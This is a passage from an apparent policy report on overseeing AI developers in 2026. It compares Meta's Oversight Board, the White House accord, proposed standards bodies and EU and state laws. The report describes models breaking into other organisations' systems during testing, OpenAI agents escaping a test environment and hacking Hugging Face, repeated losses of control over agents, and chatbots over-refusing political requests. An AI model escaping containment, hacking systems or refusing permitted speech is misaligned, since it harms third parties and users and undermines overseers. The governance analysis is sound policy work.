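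All these figures come from Meta or the Board. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility conducted an outside review, described in Meta's *Oversight Board Human Rights Review*, but Meta commissioned it in 2019 to help design the Board, before the Board had issued any rulings. Independent researchers would struggle to measure compliance because many recommendations concern how moderators and automated systems apply the rules, which can't be checked without internal data. Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta often hesitates to share this data even with the Board, citing privacy and security.

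### Decisions a company keeps to itself

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes and relax rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. One of the Board's co-chairs said the changes came as a surprise. As Engadget reported in *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a coalition of more than 250 campaigners and organisations asked the Board's members to resign together, arguing that it had "no real power". The members stayed and promised to examine the new rules through their cases.

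The Board later asked Meta to identify how its rule changes might harm LGBT people, reduce the risks and report back every six months. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility, and that was still the answer listed in Meta's table in August 2026. The Board can overturn Meta's decision on a single post under the new rules, but it could not delay the rules or make Meta consult it before adopting them.

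Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, had bypassed its ethics board in much the same way. In 2022, it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned, according to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier in *How to design an AI ethics board*. The board could only advise, yet Axon halted the project as the members left. The resignations had some effect because the members left together over one product that had already alarmed the public. This would be harder to repeat at Meta, where leaving would also end users' only outside appeal. Members can also use the threat only once. The council that replaced Axon's board reviews a limited number of products.

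### Money, members and imitators

The trust protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but it doesn't oblige Meta to put in more money. In April 2026, Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had cut its funding significantly, signalled further cuts, and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases. A month later, Board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta would secure the Board's work through 2028. The new funding was $13 million, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Meta had put $130 million into the trust in 2019.

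A company can let its overseer shrink without ever defying it, and this is a greater danger than money swaying the overseer's rulings. There is no evidence that money has swayed one.

Disputes over members can end a board sooner. In 2019, Google announced an external council to advise it on AI, faced an outcry over some of the council's members, and closed it about a week later. Schuett and colleagues cite this as one of several failures that show how difficult such boards are to design. Facebook took about two years to set up its Board and consulted widely before naming anyone, which probably helped the Board survive the arguments over its first members.

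Meta hoped that other platforms would join the Board or copy it, but none has. Klonick, a legal scholar who followed the Board's creation from inside Facebook, says in the interview that several companies considered the idea and decided their reputations were not bad enough to need it. Yoshino adds that rivals saw the Board as Meta's own, worried about confidentiality, and could read its published opinions for free. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* (April 2026) summarised reporting that Meta itself had so far declined to let the Board work formally with other companies.

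### What the Board's members want from AI developers

The campaign to extend the model to AI has grown during 2026. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticised the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on experience as a Board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. In September, Owono (2026) began a series of articles on what a global, multi-stakeholder accountability mechanism should look like with *The AI Governance Momentum*. The Oversight Board then addressed developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

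*AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of the Board, gives the fullest list of demands. It cites Anthropic's weakening of its safety policy in February 2026 as a sign that companies loosen their own rules under competition. The Oversight Board itself only partly meets the combined demands of this list and Yoshino and Lemos's.

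| What the members ask for | What the Oversight Board has |
|---|---|
| Decisions that bind the company | Yes, but only on whether content stays up |
| Funding the company cannot withdraw, preferably from a whole industry | An irrevocable trust with one contributor |
| A body that picks its own members from a worldwide pool, including engineers and people whom the technology has harmed | Control over recruitment, but too many lawyers and too few members from outside North America and Europe, by the founding member's account |
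| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Fixed terms |
| Standards the company cannot change for convenience | Human rights law, alongside rules that Meta can rewrite |
| Published reasons and public replies from the company | Yes |
| A mandate to anticipate harm | Advisory opinions when Meta asks for them |
| Findings that reach investors | Public reports, but no right to address Meta's directors |

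Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, several companies should fund it from the beginning, and that even then no single body should oversee them all.

AI developers have internal bodies with more power over releases than the Oversight Board has over Meta's products. OpenAI gave a committee of its own directors the power to stop a release on safety grounds, as Heise reported in *OpenAI founds independent body*, but the committee does not publish its decisions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the directors. Yoshino and Lemos object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it. Outsiders can judge the Oversight Board's reasoning on every case it decides, but they mostly cannot check how these internal bodies make decisions.

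### From posts to models

A binding ruling works well on a post because Meta can carry it out in seconds with almost no effort. Few rulings on AI decisions would be as easy to carry out. If a chatbot refuses to write a leaflet criticising a president and the user appeals, ordering the developer to produce that one leaflet achieves little. Stopping similar refusals may require retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. The Oversight Board deals with changes of that size through recommendations, which Meta can refuse.

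In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries with restrictive governments, compared with 14% for countries with permissive ones. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the Board tested ten models, including some from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Board has no authority over other companies' models, so it could publish the finding but could not demand a reply.

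Binding rulings would suit decisions about access better. An AI developer that suspends a user's account or turns a customer away can reverse the decision fairly easily, and Meta has begun letting the Board review how it disables accounts. A ruling could also require a developer to tell users in a particular country which subjects its chatbot avoids there, unless local law forbids the disclosure.

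Releases are much harder to reverse than content decisions. A developer cannot recall published weights, and withdrawing a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers still costs revenue and disrupts their work. Meta's record of obeying the Board is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would obey an order to give up its main product. The Board also normally acts after content is published. Its standard procedure allows 90 days for a decision. It decided two urgent cases on the Israel–Hamas war within two weeks in December 2023, but the posts were already public.

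A board for AI would have to do its work before a model is released. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could commission outside tests, and perhaps veto or delay a launch. They also warn that most members of an ethics board would lack the expertise to review a company's risk management, and that part-time members might lack the time. They add that the company's own teams might check less carefully if they relied on the board.

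The nearest precedent at Meta is an advisory opinion on Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to other people's posts. Before expanding it beyond the United States, Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out. The Board advised Meta to withhold the feature where it could cause harm until the company showed it could reduce the risk, and to stagger or delay other launches until tests showed the safeguards were adequate. An AI board would need to give much the same advice about a model. But the opinion was advice rather than a ruling, and in June 2026 Meta said it would implement the advice "in part".

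## The case for industry standards checked by outside auditors

Supporters of industry standards start from the problem that most people who could sit on an ethics board do not know enough to judge whether a model's safeguards against hacking will work. They would leave the design of controls to the developers, who understand the models, and bring in outside specialists to check that the controls work. They also want rules flexible enough to change as the models do. The Trump administration and most of the large American developers now favour some version of this approach.

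The National Law Review makes the most persuasive version of this argument. Developers know things about their systems that regulators do not. A duty to have effective controls and let independent people test them should stay useful longer than a regulation that prescribes a particular safeguard, which may soon be obsolete. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already work roughly this way, with managers running the controls, an internal team and outsiders testing them, and directors overseeing the process. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump was blunter, saying outsiders find it "very hard" to get into the models because they are so complex.

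Comparisons with other industries make AI auditing look slightly better than it is. The auditor of a listed American company checks the company's accounts against standards the company did not write, publishes an opinion, and answers to an oversight board that inspects its work. None of these has an equivalent for auditors of AI developers.

### The White House accord

The administration has expressed this approach mainly through the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the six executives who signed it with Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign.

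Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies must also make sure their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and gets any problems fixed.
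3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking was clearly a response to disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By early August, each had disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

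The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Lawyers have paid the most attention to the document's statement that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies add that they will carry out the steps whether or not they are required to.

That sentence commits nobody to anything, and Duball notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation. But the sentence could matter in Congress, because six companies that have promised to undergo audits will find it hard to argue that compulsory audits are unworkable. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked bill that would add audit requirements where AI systems help to build new models.

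### What the accord leaves open

The accord has no legal force and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review lists what a reader would need to know before trusting the audits.

The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. The auditor could be an accounting firm with no machine learning researchers, or a small laboratory that gets most of its income from the developer.

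There is also no agreed method for these audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies are supposed to work out standards together at their meetings, so for now two auditors could examine similar controls and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Companies do not have to publish the reports, so customers and legislators may have only the developer's own account of how the audit went. The board committee must see that problems are fixed, but the accord sets no deadline, and nothing obliges the committee to hold back a model in the meantime.

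The audit is also limited to whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that intends only modest safeguards and runs them competently should therefore get a clean report. None of the four layers covers the decision to release a model, accept a particular customer or enter a country, so an auditor working under the accord would have had no reason to examine OpenAI's reported work on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates.

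The administration has since filled in some dates. Its AI task force, which adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable that the White House announced:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
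|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

These deadlines are short, and outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. The order is odd, though, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due. They may help write the standards, and would then be checking their own advice.

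### Government review before release

Alongside the accord, the administration runs a scheme in which officials examine the models themselves. Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers can ask whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. This is meant to give the organisations that run critical infrastructure time to repair their defences.

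The order covers only cyber capabilities. It sets no pass mark and has no step at which officials approve a model, and under one clause this part of the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or clearance.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House three days later, but did not publish it. Nolan pieced together the main points from people familiar with the briefing and from other press reports. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. One person said neither term was clearly defined. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

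During the review, the model is kept in a secure environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the company's own staff have limited access. This could be the most useful part, because developers often use a model internally for some time before they sell it, and most oversight proposals ignore that period. One of the models behind OpenAI's security incidents this year was unreleased.

Critics with very different politics dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Companies that officials had not briefed had to decide whether to opt in to something they had not read.

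Thierer has a point about the word "voluntary". Within two weeks of the order that disclaimed any licensing power, the government issued the directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. A developer deciding whether to submit a model knows that officials can restrict it later, with penalties, if they dislike what they find. Most companies would probably rather hear an objection in the month before launch than three days after it. The scheme may therefore constrain releases quite effectively, but in large part because of the threat of compulsion.

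### Two plans for a standards body

Google and the founder of its AI laboratory have proposed something more permanent than an accord. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which other writers sometimes call the Federal AI Regulation Organization. Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include both independent directors and company representatives. Any company that had built a frontier model would become a member. Until experts agree on a test of capability, the threshold for a frontier model could be 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, a figure other regulations already use.

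At first, FARO would mostly check paperwork. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and an established audit firm would check each year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. Audits against technical standards would begin once those standards existed.

Google wants three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from standard sets of documents, companies could fix problems or submit a plan before an audit report became final, and the reports would go to FARO in confidence. Each has a sensible purpose, such as keeping security flaws from attackers, but together they limit the auditor considerably. Google's example of a standard document is the model card, a summary of a model's tests and limits that developers usually publish anyway, so an auditor restricted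 to model cards would know little beyond what is publicly available.

Google is also unclear about how much would be compulsory. Google's white paper compares FARO with private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, refers to "independent, voluntary audits" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. One of the white paper's models is the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join. State medical boards, which are government bodies, license doctors and can stop them practising.

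Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and now chairs it, published a bolder plan in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under this plan, the body would test models itself, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Any model that passed certain benchmark scores would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Tests would cover cyber and biological threats, attempts to bypass safeguards and signs of deception. The body would update them about once a quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

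Developers would first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' 'FINRA for AI' proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, support the proposal. Developers disagree about the government's role. Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI would build up an existing federal testing centre but had not addressed whether the centre should be able to stop a release.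 Meta rejects review before release and does not mention external audits in its main policy statement, but Zuckerberg has signed an accord that promises them.

The four schemes put the power to stop a release in quite different places:

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company picks | Whether the company's own controls work | The company |
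| August framework | Officials from several agencies | National security risks of closed models | The company, though officials hold other powers |
| Google's FARO | Audit firms reporting to FARO | Whether the company followed its own framework, and later technical standards | Unclear |
| Hassabis's body | The body's own testers, with government help | What the model can do, and whether it deceives | The company at first, then the body |

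The administration took an early interest in a standards body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recount that within three days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order to create one, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration's latest step, the meeting of 3 December, concerned the accord, so the body is very unlikely to be running by the end of the year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards authority, which would begin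 without a government supervisor.

### Where FINRA gets its power

Google and Hassabis both cite FINRA as a model. Brokers obey FINRA partly because membership is compulsory, so an expelled firm has no alternative body to join.

When Congress authorised self-regulatory associations of brokers in 1938, firms could choose whether to join. Members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which made staying out expensive. Congress made membership mandatory in 1983.

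FINRA also gets authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can reject its rules. Brokers can appeal disciplinary decisions to the Commission and then to a federal court. This supervision protects brokers from a private body run partly by their competitors, and FINRA's powers legally depend on it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the Commission had a chance to review the decision.

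A voluntary AI body would have neither support. A developer that disliked its findings could leave. Hassabis expects that compulsion "could quickly follow", but he skips the difficult step of getting Congress to act, which would almost certainly be necessary. The brokers' early history suggests an interim arrangement that gives members a commercial advantage. Government departments, insurers or cloud providers could insist on models the body had reviewed, so a developer outside it would lose sales.

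There are also far fewer AI developers than brokers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and doesn't depend on any one of them. A frontier AI body might have only six or eight members, each paying a large part of the body's budget, so it would be reluctant to offend any of them. An agreement among so few competitors to slow down would also raise antitrust questions, unless a public agency supervised it.

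### How deep an audit should go

An "audit" can mean a week spent reading documents or a year spent inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish them. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Auditors at higher levels see more and rely less on what the company tells them, and level 4 is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

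Accountants make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. It lets readers judge how much confidence to place in a clean report, and it would do the same here. The signatories of the White House accord did not commit to any level, and a company could choose an audit that falls short of level 1 without violating the accord's text.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine more than the products a company sells, including its internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Such an audit could cover some of the deployment decisions that the accord misses, because an auditor who can examine how managers decide to release a model can also report if they ignored their own staff.

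Giving auditors more access does not settle who picks them. Anthropic has proposed assigning auditors at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. The developer might still pay for the audit, but it could not choose a lenient firm, and a firm would gain nothing by pleasing it. This would be cheap, and the signatories could adopt it without waiting for a law. But it requires a pool of competent auditors, which Brundage and colleagues say the field still has to build.

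### One country's rules

Almost all of this is American, which is awkward for companies that sell worldwide. Google hopes that other governments will sign reciprocity agreements, so that a model verified by FARO would automatically count as verified in their countries. Those governments would then be trusting a body over which an American agency had the final veto.

The difficulty is worse when the US government makes the demand. Google suggests that the Commerce Department could supervise FARO, but that department required licences for transfers of Anthropic's models in June. Under its supervision, FARO could hardly judge independently whether Anthropic should have resisted, or whether a developer should refuse the American military.

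A recent international attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, among them France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

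OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted both the Paris Call and the White House accord, Google and Meta only the accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call. A developer can choose the set of promises that suits it. The two governments with the most power over frontier developers have not joined the Paris Call, though both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety with far more signatories.

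### Who has a seat

The people who would live with the results have little part in any of these schemes. A president and six executives signed the accord. Officials drew up the August framework and showed it to a small group of companies. Google's board would have independent directors and industry representatives, and Hassabis's would include technical experts and people from the open-source community. Neither plan reserves a place for civil society groups, workers, or the hospitals and banks that a hacking model might attack. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that the rules should include representatives of civil society and give more voice to users, creators and others whom AI affects.

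Whoever designs the body also decides which harms it looks for. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this criticism of FARO. Google would give cyberattacks and weapons a special regulator and leave most harms from everyday products to existing law, with some amendments. That division may be reasonable, but the company that proposed it has an interest in where the lines are drawn.

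Defenders reply that technical depth matters more. Hassabis sees it as a strength that the body would be "technically focused", and Google wants FARO to pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances. Whether someone can trick a model into helping to make a pathogen is a question of fact, and giving campaigners a vote would not help answer it. Much of the evidence is secret. A larger board would also be slower, in an industry where a month's delay is expensive.

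This reply is right about the testing itself but much weaker on what to do with the results. Suppose the testers find that a model helps moderately skilled hackers break into older hospital systems and also helps hospitals find the same flaws. Deciding whether to release it means weighing one group's risk against another's benefit, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to do that. The same is true of choosing the "trusted partners" under the June order. A large bank with early access can repair its systems before launch, while a rural hospital that nobody thought to include will be exposed at launch. Hospital representatives could usefully argue about who gets early access without seeing any classified tests.

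Both plans cite FINRA as a model. American law requires at least one FINRA director to represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and to have no ties to a broker. Members from outside the industry outnumber brokers on its current board.

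## The case for mandatory regulation

FINRA can discipline brokers because American law requires them to register with it. Advocates of mandatory rules for AI think developers should face a similar legal requirement, because they expect a developer to comply with a voluntary scheme only until doing so requires a serious sacrifice.

### Why consent might not be enough

Advocates of mandatory regulation mainly cite competition. Suppose five developers agree to hold back any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, and a sixth does not join. The sixth can take customers from the other five while they wait, and each of the five has to worry that another will give up first. Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. A chief executive who believes that won't wait long because a review body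 asks. A law that imposes the same delay on all six removes most of the advantage of refusing, so a cautious developer has a commercial reason to want one.

Members can also leave a voluntary scheme. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, relies on developers' goodwill for early access. Rost explains that it cannot demand documents, require changes to a model or block a release, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses it access. The Institute publishes testing software that evaluators elsewhere can use, so its main problem is probably not a lack of skill.

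Reviewers who need a company's consent mostly see what the company shows them. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An assessor invited in by those firms would have depended on someone mentioning the breakouts. This weakness is not unique to AI. The research group MSI Integrity concluded in 2020 that multi-stakeholder initiatives in many industries had failed to hold companies to account.

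Finally, no outside body has a standing power to stop an American release on safety grounds. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to domestic dangers.

Rost compares six arrangements on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether anyone outside can correct or halt the system), non-domination (whether the people affected can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether the right level of government decides) and resilience. Voluntary commitments by AI developers fail on four of the six dimensions, the worst result of any arrangement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, does best. It can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation, and Rost rates it strong on accountability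 and corrigibility.

Advocates of regulation can take two useful points from this comparison. First, a regulator can order a company to switch a system off without knowing how the system works inside, so a lack of such knowledge limits the regulator's ability to test systems much more than its ability to stop them. Second, for products that keep changing, the FDA and the manufacturer agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make freely, and any other change goes back to the regulator. Rost suggests that developers' safety frameworks could work the same way, which would partly answer the complaint that regulators cannot keep up with frequent updates.

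Rost admits that the sample cannot show whether voluntary commitments do badly because they are badly designed or because the models are so capable. This limits the practical argument only somewhat, because a law could fix weak design. A bigger caution is that the FDA has authorised no device based on generative AI. Its good record comes from narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess.

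### What the laws require in December 2026

Three laws matter most for frontier developers, and only the European one lets officials take a model off the market.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models of "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Broadly the same companies as in California |
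| What they must disclose or assess | Technical documents, copyright policy and training summary; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction and security | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and similar reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
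| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Power over releases | Officials can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no approval to launch | None | None |

The EU's rules apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters, and systemic-risk models are not exempt even if their weights are published. Developers whose models were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. To help companies comply, the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it after consulting many outside groups, although Rost cites criticism that industry had better access than civil society. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI,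 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law. A company that stays out of the White House accord has no obligations under it. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory decides which risks are acceptable, promises not to release a model that poses greater ones, and normally gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale.

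The AI Office began using its powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding requests for information. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. In November, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

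Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market as well as fine its developer. The Commission can therefore stop a product, but unlike under a licensing system, developers can launch without prior approval, and the Commission will usually have to gather evidence before it acts.

According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers. It requires the largest ones to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also bars developers from punishing staff who report serious dangers. These provisions do not let officials delay a launch.

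SB 53 comes closest to constraining a release by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied. The requirement makes a voluntary promise legally enforceable, which is an advance on self-assessment. But the developer writes the promise and can change it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for one violation is also no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the requirement covers.

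New York's law copies much of California's and adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained such a ban, and asked a group of experts for advice.

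*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, third-party assessment and a system for reporting incidents. It took no position on any bill and called its approach "trust but verify". SB 53 adopted much of this approach, but its verification is limited because it does not require an outside audit. Both states thus considered barring developers from releasing dangerous models but settled for requiring them to describe such models.

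### Law after the harm: California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act under general laws once something has gone wrong. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleged, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

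The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safety work. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it operates and surrender any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

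Press accounts of the complaint mention nuisance and unfair competition law rather than SB 53. SB 53 probably would not have helped much, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. General law therefore covered conduct that SB 53 missed, including how OpenAI tested unreleased models.

The case also tests the claim that compulsion produces information. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The office says the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. If these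 claims are accurate, legal power did not produce the facts quickly, but it did create a legal risk for withholding them, because the alleged obstruction is now part of a lawsuit. A voluntary assessor who received the same response could only have recorded it.

Even so, the suit came four months after the break-in, so whatever the judge orders will protect future victims but not Hugging Face. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, an order issued after the harm would come far too late.

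### Proposals for a power to block

Several developers accept some version of this argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that governments should test frontier models as they do cars, aircraft and drugs, and that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if the models do not meet high safety standards.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and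 the most capable models would publish a review of it.

The framework lists four violations on which a government agency could act:

- The company has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or competent enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

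The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, governments could let the agency act only on these four violations, not on its own view of the risk. They could also require it to seek each remedy in court.

This power to block is weaker than it sounds. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", so the agency might have to wait until a dangerous model is on sale, and its ban would then apply to the next one. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer must have a new airliner certified before selling it to airlines. Anthropic presents these measures as options, and says governments could start with something lighter and reconsider as models improve.

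OpenAI's June proposal would require testing by a federal centre before release. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the testers could not block a release, and that if they missed a deadline, the developer could launch anyway. An understaffed centre would therefore let models through by default. Microsoft went further in 2023, when it suggested that a regulator license the most capable models.

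### Bills in Congress

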